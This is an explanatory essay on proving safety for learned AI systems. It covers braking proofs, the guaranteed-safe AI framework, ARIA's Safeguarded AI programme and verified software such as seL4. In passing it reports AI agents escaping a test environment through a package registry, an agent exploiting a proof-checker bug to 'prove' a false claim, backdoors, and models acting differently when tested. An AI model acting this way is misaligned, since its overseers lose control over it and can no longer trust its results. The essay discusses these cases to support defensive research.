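# Provable safety for AI systems whose behaviour is learned

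## What does it mean to prove a system safe, and what changes when its behaviour is learned?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement. It began with computer programs and later spread to machines that move. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) lists cars, aircraft, trains and surgical robots among the designs that users of a single proof tool had verified. In that work, people write down the rule that governs the machine. The most capable AI systems instead get their behaviour from training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until a network's outputs score well, and nobody writes down the rule. Some researchers, notably Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), still want such systems to carry mathematical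 guarantees. Whether that is possible depends largely on what a safety proof is about and what it leaves out.

A safety proof starts from a world model and a specification. The world model describes mathematically how actions change the system's surroundings, and the specification states mathematically which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. The proof is a finite chain of logical steps showing that the specification holds in every case the model allows. The trusted base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be right for its conclusion to hold in reality.

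Testing establishes much less than proof does. Kang and Kim observe in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) that a claim of safety covers every input and every number of steps, while a passed test covers one input and one run. Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. A computer with n bits of memory has finitely many states, at most 2ⁿ, but real machines have billions of bits, so there are far too many states to test them all.

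Accumulating test mileage also doesn't help much when failures are rare. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) take the human rate to be one fatal accident per million hours and ask for a car with a thousandth of that rate. Evidence for that would require about 30 billion miles of driving, and changing one line of the planning software would mean starting again. They also prove that a car which crashes on average once in N hours has at least a 13 per cent chance of completing N hours without a crash. For rare crashes, the chance is closer to 37 per cent.

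### A car and a wall

A small example shows how a proof gets round this. A car approaches a wall at speed v, with a gap d in front of it. Its brakes can take off b metres per second in every second, its engine can add at most a, and its controller makes a decision every t seconds. The specification is that the car never hits the wall, or more exactly that its speed is zero if the gap ever shrinks to zero. The controller follows one rule. It may accelerate only if

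d ≥ v·t + a·t²/2 + (v + a·t)²/(2b),

and otherwise it brakes as hard as it can. The first two terms give the distance the car covers while it accelerates for one interval. The last gives the distance it then needs to stop from its new, higher speed. With v = 20 m/s, b = 5, a = 2 and t = 0.1 s, the terms come to 2 m, 0.01 m and 40.80 m, so the threshold is about 42.8 m.

The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds in every initial state and that every step preserves, so it always holds. Here the invariant is that the gap is at least the stopping distance, d ≥ v²/(2b). At 20 m/s, the gap must be at least 40 m. In the usual form of the argument, which Kang and Kim give, the invariant must also exclude a violation.

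Suppose, then, that the invariant holds when the controller makes a decision.

- If the controller accelerates for the full interval, the new gap is d − v·t − a·t²/2 and the new speed is v + a·t. The rule permitted this only if the new gap is at least (v + a·t)²/(2b), and that is the invariant again, written for the new speed. Stopping the clock earlier in the interval, or pressing the pedal less hard, only reduces the room the car needs.
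- If the controller brakes for s seconds, the gap shrinks by v·s − b·s²/2. The stopping distance falls from v²/(2b) to (v − b·s)²/(2b), which is a drop of exactly v·s − b·s²/2. Both sides of the inequality lose the same amount, so the invariant survives. Once the car has stopped, braking holds it still.

The rule allows no other option, so a car that starts with enough room still has enough room after any number of decisions. Since d can never be less than v²/(2b), if the gap is zero, the car's speed must also be zero. These few lines of algebra cover every speed, every gap and a drive of any length.

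For example, a car 43 m from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s may accelerate because the gap exceeds 42.8 m. A tenth of a second later, it is 40.99 m away, travelling at 20.2 m/s, and the test fails. If it then brakes to a standstill, it stops 19 cm short of the wall.

Now suppose a programmer forgets that the car gains speed during the interval and writes the threshold as v·t + v²/(2b). Take a car that starts at 20 m/s, accelerates whenever this rule allows, and, once it starts braking, keeps braking until it stops. It stops safely from starting gaps of 50, 55 and 65 m, but from 60 m it hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s. A tester who tried only the first three distances would have passed the rule. The proof fails in the acceleration case, where the threshold is 81 cm too short at 20 m/s.

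KeYmaera, the tool in the tutorial by Quesel and colleagues, automates much of this work. Their example has a stop sign instead of the wall, and its threshold is the one above with the terms rearranged. When they deliberately left out the braking condition, the failed proof attempt produced an inequality that amounts to that condition. The tool also produced a counterexample in which a car is 23 m from the sign and travelling at 986 m/s, an unrealistic speed that the model allows because it has no speed limit.

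The same reasoning appears in more realistic settings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a safe following distance for two moving cars, which reduces to the wall formula when the car in front is stationary. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states as a theorem that their car-following rule is safe. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the logic behind KeYmaera to a controller from the Autoware driving software.

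### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation is correct, but it applies to a mathematical model of a car. For it to hold for a real car, the brakes must slow the car by at least 5 m/s² on any surface it drives on, and the engine must accelerate it by no more than 2 m/s². The sensors must report the true gap and speed. Each decision must arrive within 0.1 s of the last and take effect immediately. The wall must not move, and the car must start at least its stopping distance away from it. The software must also compute the rule as written, even though the proof uses exact numbers and a processor rounds them.

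None of this is pedantry. For the car that starts 43 m away at 20 m/s, small departures from the model have these effects:

| Departure from the model | Speed at which the car hits the wall |
|---|---|
| Brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 9.0 m/s |
| Next decision comes after 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s | 5.2 m/s |
| Sensor reads 43 m when the gap is 42 m | 2.9 m/s |

Engineers can move an assumption out of the trusted base and into the theorem, but the system must then behave more cautiously. Quesel and colleagues let the braking force vary between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum, and prove safety from the minimum. If that minimum is 4 m/s², the threshold at 20 m/s rises from 42.8 m to 53 m, so the car must begin braking 10.2 m earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a car allows for unlimited braking by the vehicle ahead. It must then treat that vehicle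 as already stationary, and traffic cannot flow under that assumption. They want regulators to set the figures that cars assume.

The rest has to go into an operational domain, the stated conditions under which the guarantee applies. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) gives the example of speeds up to 100 km/h in Gothenburg during daytime, and remarks that listing all such conditions at the start of a project is notably difficult. Attempting a proof helps, because the proof cannot be completed until someone has written down the assumptions it needs.

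The trusted base also includes whatever checks the proof. A verifier is a procedure that establishes that a system meets its specification relative to the world model, and it is sound if everything it certifies is true in the model. To keep the trusted part small, a verifier can issue a proof certificate, which a much simpler program can check. For example, in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines in the proof language Lean. Nobody had to read every line, because according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it was enough to establish that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the result. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann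 Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Proof checkers have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in 2026 in rival checkers and in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every proof, as AI models became good at finding such flaws. Kang and Kim report that one AI agent used a kernel bug to "prove" a plainly false statement. The remedy was to verify the checkers themselves. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

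Proof checking is fairly reliable. A safety proof is more vulnerable than a theorem about primes to a mismatch between model and world, because it concerns a system that will be deployed. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI through its package registry, a service for fetching software. The testers who validated the environment had treated the registry as only a way to fetch packages, but it could also send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a safety proof for the environment as the testers understood it would have been valid, and the escape would still have happened.

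### The same car with a trained network

We now replace the written rule with a trained network that takes in d and v and outputs an acceleration. This network is called a learned policy, meaning a rule, stored in its trained weights, for turning observations into actions.

The earlier proof followed the text of the rule. The "if" gave two cases, and algebra settled each. KeYmaera works the same way, with one proof rule for each kind of program statement. For an assignment it substitutes the new value, for a choice it requires a proof of both branches, and for a loop it needs an invariant. These proofs succeed because the programmer had already put the reason for safety into the text. In the earlier rule, the test on d came from working out how much room a braking car needs.

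A network's code contains no such reasons. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and, in one common design, replaces negative sums with zero. The next layer does the same. Karpathy's *microgpt*, published in February 2026, is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a small GPT-type language model, and Karpathy describes everything beyond those lines as just efficiency. Training does not change the code that runs such a network. In the case of the car, the same code runs a network that brakes in good time and one that speeds up towards the wall, so anything provable from the code alone would have to be true of both.

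So the proof has to cover the weights, which makes the old method hard to apply. Every unit that replaces negative sums with zero splits the argument into two cases, so three hundred such units give up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. Many of these combinations can never occur, but the prover can't tell from the code which ones matter, and none of them corresponds to an idea like "too close". Nobody chose the weights to preserve an invariant, so the prover also can't tell from the network which invariant to try.

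Part of the old proof still holds. The stopping distance depends on the brakes, not on who or what is driving, and the induction works for any controller that accelerates only when the test allows it and brakes fully otherwise. But we still need a reason to believe that the network is such a controller.

### Three forms of guarantee

An engineer can try to prove that one network with fixed weights brakes whenever the test fails, for every gap and speed in a stated range. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) takes this approach to cruise control behind another car. It first proves that a set of permitted actions is safe, using the stopping-distance invariant with relative distance and speed, and then verifies the network against that set. Decisions come at most 0.1 s apart, and the guarantee has no time limit. However, the guarantee covers only one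 set of weights, so it no longer applies once the network is retrained.

The second possibility is to leave the network unexamined and enforce the test outside it. In the design by Selvaraj and colleagues, a "nominal controller" proposes an acceleration, and a separate safety controller, often called a safety filter, passes it on or substitutes a safe one. The proof allows the proposal to be any number within physical limits, so it holds whether the proposal comes from a classical control law, a network trained by reinforcement learning or a random number generator. It also still holds after the network is retrained. The phrase "for every" now covers policies as well as gaps and speeds.

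This is a strong result for a few lines of algebra, but it depends on complete mediation, the condition that every effect the system can have passes through the checked component. If the network can reach the engine by another wire, the theorem no longer covers the car. The harm must also be defined in quantities that can be measured at the boundary, which is easy for hitting a wall but much harder for most other harms people worry about. The guarantee also does not ensure that the car gets anywhere, since a policy that stays parked satisfies it.

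The remaining form of guarantee puts an upper bound, p, on the probability that the car hits the wall, for approaches drawn from a stated distribution of speeds, gaps and road surfaces. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a sound bound of this kind as a quantitative guarantee if it comes from a verifier and a world model. Test data can support a similar figure without a verifier or a world model, but on stronger assumptions. In their simplest example, a car that has driven a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is a little generous, because a car that averages exactly one failure per million miles would still complete such a run more than a third of the time.

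The larger difficulty is that a probabilistic guarantee holds only for the stated distribution of inputs, which may not match the inputs the system meets. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and then data from earlier miles would no longer reflect current traffic. An adversary looks for inputs that cause failure instead of drawing them from a distribution. With the programmer's faulty threshold, a car that starts at 20 m/s crashes from more than a quarter of all starting gaps above 42 m, so it could not be proved safe for every gap. Yet the probability of a crash is zero if the stated distribution contains only starts at that speed from 50, 55 and 65 m.

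## What do the proposals for guaranteed-safe AI promise?

In May 2024 Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, proposed holding powerful AI systems to the kind of standard that society already sets for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for any approach in which a system comes with a quantitative guarantee derived from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The example of the car in front of the wall had all three. Their examples include translating code between programming languages, household robots, medical advisers and an AI that plans climate interventions. They hope the approach will eventually work for systems more intelligent than people.

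### The definition

Their Definition 3.1 sets three conditions. The specification should express how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. And the world model should include every future effect of the system and its surroundings that matters to the specification, erring where possible towards allowing for too many effects. This last condition is the most demanding. For the specification "the car never hits the wall", the model needs to include only the car's speed and its distance from the wall, but for "the AI never harms anyone", it might need to include almost anything.

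An appendix puts this into mathematics:

- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
- A verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and its answer is a set of possible values.

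The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies within a permissible range.

The world model returns a set of distributions because it has to express two kinds of uncertainty. Some unknowns have probabilities, such as how often a sensor misreads. Others are Knightian, meaning nobody can put a defensible probability on them, and the guarantee must hold whichever possibility is true. Suppose the car's brakes may decelerate it at anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s². The set then has one member for each possible deceleration, and ψ could be the lowest probability, across all of them, that the car never hits the wall. A full proof gives the single value 1. A weaker verifier might return the range from 0.999 to 1, and a regulator would have to decide whether that is good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, because human behaviour is probably too complex for a model that is both accurate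 and easy to audit. The model allows for a whole class of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to cover all of them.

The appendix lets a verifier estimate ψ, so read literally it would admit an ordinary test suite. Only the main text's demand for a guarantee excludes them, so a lot depends on what counts as a guarantee in the paper. A formal proof for all inputs qualifies, and so does a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. Where neither is available, an estimate of such a bound also qualifies if it converges on the right answer as computing time grows.

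### Three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it. The three scales are independent, so entries in the same row of this table are not equally strong.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges follow their intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
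| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Test templates with randomised content |
| 4 | Formally verified abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with learned components for some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
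| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, using internal states as well |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known bound on what remains uncovered |
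| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. The step from 7 to 8 matters in practice because a level 7 search would cover every input in the limit, but a team that stops it after a week cannot tell how much is left. At level 8, a formula gives that figure. Yet Definition 3.1 also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit, and *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme, counts level 7 methods as guaranteed-safe AI. The label therefore covers everything from a proof that a person can read to an estimate that will be right eventually. Anyone offered a "guaranteed safe" system would need to ask which kind of guarantee it has.

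The proof about the car and the wall reaches level 10 for its verifier, because anyone with school algebra can check it. Its specification is at level 3, a limited property written by hand. Level 3 also seems fairer for its world model than the level 4 or 5 that Dalrymple and colleagues give hand-built engineering models, because nobody derived the car's braking figure from fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect one system to mix levels, with rigorous models of its own sensors and looser ones of the society around it.

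Errors in the world model weaken whatever the verifier proves. In the simplest example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved that the policy is safe for n steps. The policy is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that makes ten decisions a second, with ε at one in a million, that lower bound is 96 per cent for an hour of operation and 42 per cent for a day. Long guarantees therefore need an extremely accurate model. As a way to keep guarantees short, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move into a safe mode.

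### The case against relying on tests

A clean test record proves little partly because failures can be rare, as the test-mileage calculation showed. Dalrymple and colleagues add two situations in which even a huge number of tests could mislead.

The first involves an adversary. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone with access to training could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. Dalrymple adds that users embed models in programs that call them repeatedly, and there are even more possible programs of this kind than possible prompts.

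The second is a system that can tell when it is being tested. If some feature of the input appears only in evaluations, a system that acts to subvert them can behave well when that feature is present and differently when it is absent. More tests of the same kind would only add to the false confidence. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every input in the model, whether or not it looks like a test. This helps only if the model also covers the conditions the system will meet in use.

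These arguments make a convincing case against relying on tests alone. They don't show that a proof is available, which the proposal treats as a matter for research. The proposal compares AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is a little generous, because engineers had a theory of loads and materials to develop, and there is no comparable theory yet of what a trained network will do.

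One objection is that the world is too complex to model. Proponents reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. That is plausible, but such a model could exist inside the AI in a form nobody can audit.

The proposals allow for another route, in which researchers could extract an understandable policy from a trained network and prove things about it directly, without a separate world model. The paper recommends a range of methods, including both proofs and tests that need few resources. It also gives political reasons for explicit guarantees. Outsiders can dispute a written specification, and parties that distrust one another can check the same proof certificate, much as states verify compliance with nuclear treaties.

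### Provably compliant systems

Tegmark and Omohundro, who later joined the 2024 paper, made an earlier and more radical proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They describe their approach as the only one that guarantees control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They argue that finding a proof can be extremely hard, while checking one is mechanical and takes little computation. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust search for the proof, as long as a small checker they do trust checks the result. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot prove something false. This protects people only if the checker is sound, as the kernel bugs in the previous section showed.

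The main ingredient is proof-carrying code, an idea that the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A program arrives together with a proof that running it will meet certain specifications, and the recipient checks the proof before running anything. Early applications concerned modest properties such as type safety, which rules out certain kinds of mix-up between data. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the method to requirements such as never lying and never escaping. They divide the work into four tasks:

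1. discovering the algorithms and knowledge that the program needs;
2. writing the specification;
3. generating code that meets it;
4. generating the proof.

Machine learning already does the first task better than people in many areas. The researchers want people to keep control of the second task, with AI helping to spot gaps, and expect AI to take over the third and fourth.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the code eventually deployed will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. Networks would make the discoveries, and then either an AI would write conventional code that captures them or interpretability tools would convert the network into code automatically. The verifier would check this code, as with the car's braking rule, rather than the network's weights.

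The approach depends on whether that conversion works for the abilities people most want. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that machine-learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program. As a reason for doubt, Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. If other domains are similar, an understandable model of a system's surroundings will be easier to write down than an understandable version of its skill. They call this an empirical question, and the answer may differ between domains.

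Verified code also achieves little if people can still run unverified code. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want chips that run a program only if it comes with a valid proof. They would put similar checks on chip factories, drones and other machines, and set rules for who may change the requirements. They compare the arrangement to drug approval, except that hardware would enforce it automatically. Every maker of powerful hardware would have to follow the same global standard. Otherwise, a malicious user could run an openly available model on a chip that doesn't require a proof.

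### The gatekeeper

The best-funded attempt to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 framework. The original plan was to keep the neural network in the deployed system and surround it with what Dalrymple calls a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper has three parts, each built from existing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

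The first group of models helps experts write a specification and a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and people audit both. A second group searches for proofs that the probability of harm stays below a set bound, and a formally verified checker examines them. Third, a training process turns a powerful general model into a specialised network that is easier to verify. Any counterexamples from failed proof attempts can go back into the training data.

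One of Dalrymple's sample specifications bounds the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The comparison with doing nothing matters because the AI should not fail its specification over accidents it had no part in.

Proving in advance that a network is safe in every situation may take exponentially long. In that case, the verifier can run alongside the network and check each action or plan as it comes up. If the check fails, control passes to a backup policy that performs less well but has stronger guarantees. On an electricity grid, for example, the AI might propose which power stations to run for the next hour, and the plan would take effect only if it came with a certificate that the risk of a blackout was below the agreed limit. This is the same kind of safety filter as in the car example, but it uses a much more elaborate model.

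The versions differ in what the proof is about:

| Version | What the proof covers | Role of the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant systems | Program code and the hardware that runs it | Finds algorithms, code and proofs; generally absent from the deployed system |
| Gatekeeper that certifies in advance | The network's weights, together with the world model | Controls the system |
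| Gatekeeper that checks during operation | Each proposed action or plan, and the backup policy | Proposes actions |

The 2024 framework allows all three because it permits any method of producing the AI, provided that the verifier can establish that either the AI or its output meets the specification. The three differ greatly in practice. A proof about weights no longer applies when someone retrains the network. Checks on actions survive retraining, but they have to keep pace with the network's actions, and they need complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through the gatekeeper.

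### ARIA changes course

The programme also had a political aim. Dalrymple argued that governments and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if it was credible that this approach would make the world safe enough to lift the restriction in under 15 years and, until then, deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI. Under those assumptions, cooperation was a rational choice in a simple game-theoretic model. ARIA would supply the evidence, first with a learned controller that had proven safety bounds and still outperformed uncertified rivals in simulation, and then with a real deployment.

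Work began in mid-2024. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 nine British teams, two of them led from Oxford, were preparing applications. For the machine-learning part, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a plan to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation, and to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they write full proposals.

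In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled that part. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon "by default", so a dedicated team would add much less than it once would have. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen no winner, and linked this to the reduced value of the work. The interview does not discuss the quality of the proposals. ARIA moved the money to the programme's tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

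The cancellation is little evidence about whether the gatekeeper can work, because ARIA withdrew before the chosen organisation could try to build the certified controller and so test the programme's central technical claim. Dalrymple's forecast about AI capabilities has held up well for proof search. In 2026, according to SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a team used general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. But the cancelled work also included modelling complex real systems and training networks that are easy to verify. However good an AI is at finding proofs, it still needs an accurate model of the grid and a network whose safety can be proved.

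ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy and transport. That round was supposed to show a way to deploy AI with far less risk than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This matters because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI that runs behind it, and anyone who can download a dangerous model can run it without one.

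Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 framework, took over as programme director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. The second thesis, by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026. It gives two reasons for shifting the goal towards making society more resilient: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The judgement about consensus weakens the original case for the programme, which relied on coordinated adoption. It weakens the case for Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware scheme even more, because that scheme cannot work without a worldwide standard. This political judgement does not affect whether a proof about a learned controller is possible.

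### The turn to cybersecurity

Ammann wrote the SoTA Letters piece to explain the choice of cybersecurity. AI models had begun to find serious flaws in heavily audited software, including one that had survived for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD. Defenders can use the same models, but attackers can exploit a flaw until defenders install the fix on working systems. A proof could rule out a whole class of flaws at once. Dalrymple had already given another reason in the ARIA interview, that results come faster in information technology. The first candidate was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose sites now communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

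Both the application and the thing being verified have changed. In these projects, AI agents write code and search for the proof, and a trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof. This is much closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal than to the original gatekeeper, because the proof is again about a program, and the weights of the AI that wrote it don't matter.

Specifications are also easier to write for software than for harm to people, although opinions differ on how easy. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. Ammann says in the SoTA Letters piece that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Ammann expects this to become the main weakness as proof search takes fewer resources, so the second thesis includes work on tools that help people inspect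 specifications for hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

ARIA remains interested in learned controllers. Ammann still lists, as a later goal, systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together carry a certificate. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed an Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents as active in September 2026. The first-round application teams may also finish their work. ARIA reports that one of them, SAILS, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test solutions. This is useful groundwork, but it comes well before anyone could compare a certified controller with an uncertified one.

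By November 2026 ARIA had awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. More awards may follow, since ARIA now accepts proposals on a rolling basis. Each team receives £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and an independent red team attacks their work in every cycle. Even a system with a valid proof needs this testing, because an attacker can attack the proof's assumptions.

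## What have proofs delivered where people or machines write the code?

ARIA's cybersecurity projects enter a field where engineers had been proving properties of working programs for well over a decade before AI could do much of the work. Other people had also tried hard to break the results. Any guarantee about a learned policy has to hold up against that record.

### A kernel and a compiler

The best-known example is the microkernel seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that must run with full privileges, so a bug in it can expose everything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and a machine-checked proof of about 480,000 lines. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, eleven proving it correct and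 another nine improving their proof tools.

The main theorem is functional correctness, meaning that for every input the C code does what its specification requires. This rules out buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and several other classic security holes. Further proofs show that the kernel enforces its access rules and can stop programs in separate partitions from interfering with one another. The team also proved that the compiled binary preserves the meaning of the C code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. The kernel is still nearly as fast as an unverified microkernel, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206.

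CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into low-level instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy wrote it and proved that the translation preserves the meaning of the source program. The code and proof together come to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why this took much less work than seL4. A compiler's specification is short because the output only has to mean the same as the input, whereas nobody can state concisely what a correct microkernel does. A compiler also works in separate passes, more than ten in CompCert's case, so the proof divides into parts too.

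An independent experiment then compared CompCert with compilers that had no proof. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, developed Csmith, which generates random C programs to expose compiler bugs. If two compilers turn the same source into programs that behave differently, at least one is wrong. In 2011 Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers. Those in CompCert were in a front end that the proof did not yet cover and in the model of the hardware. Testing found bugs in the middle section of every other compiler but found none in CompCert's after about six processor-years. This is unusually good evidence because the same tests ran against both kinds of compiler.

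### Attacking a helicopter

Human attackers can find flaws that random tests miss. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), the American military research agency DARPA set a "red team" of professional penetration testers against several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots. The attackers had all the documentation and source code but no physical access to the vehicles, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

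The red team first attacked the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them within six weeks. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly it themselves.

Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language designed to rule out memory errors. The new version had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved, among other things, that the software would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The red team had another six weeks and could not break in.

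For the second phase, the engineers added a computer running seL4 with two partitions. One held the verified code, including the link to the ground station, and the other held the Linux operating system and an unverified camera application. Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way. This time the red team also had full administrator rights over the Linux partition from the start. After six weeks they could neither get out of that partition nor disturb the vehicles' operation. In one test they attacked while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working.

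The helicopter later gained a verified geofence, a safety filter that overrides any behaviour that would take the aircraft outside a set area. In the final demonstration, neither malware from a rogue maintenance worker nor an infected camera module could make the helicopter leave that area.

Two of the three people who wrote this account worked at DARPA, and a failed attack is evidence only about the methods that were tried. But a red team with the same access and the same six weeks had beaten every vehicle beforehand. The seL4 proof also gives reason to expect untried attacks to fail, because it covers any program that runs in the Linux partition. It does not cover faulty hardware, and no proof about onboard software can stop an enemy from jamming the radio.

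### Where verified systems failed

Verified systems have had serious bugs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of the same data on several servers and must keep the copies consistent even when messages arrive late or out of order. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

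| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require servers to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's verifier could pass an incorrect program if it received a signal from the operating system |
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the proved part and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when it got only part of one |
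| Proved protocols | 0 | |

One of the Chapar bugs arose even though the proof was valid. The algorithm was proved correct only for a network that delivers every message once, but the shim layer used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Suppose one user stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads "Request" and stores a reply. If the network then delivers a second copy of the "NA" message, the server applies it again, and a third user sees the reply but finds "NA" in place of the request.

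Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for errors in the protocols. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many. The components where the bugs occurred are typically a few hundred lines long, so engineers know where to concentrate their tests. The researchers' toolkit for testing these components detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They acknowledge that three prototypes are a small sample, but the CompCert bugs fit the same pattern.

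kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar, more recent case. Random testing of a verified version of zlib, the compression library from the previous section, uncovered a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that Lean programs need to run. The program's proof assumed that this code was correct.

### How AI changed the cost

Until recently, few people could do this work. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. They also advise against verifying existing code, because developing a program and its proof together is easier. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) still found considerable disagreement about whether verified software was practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects.

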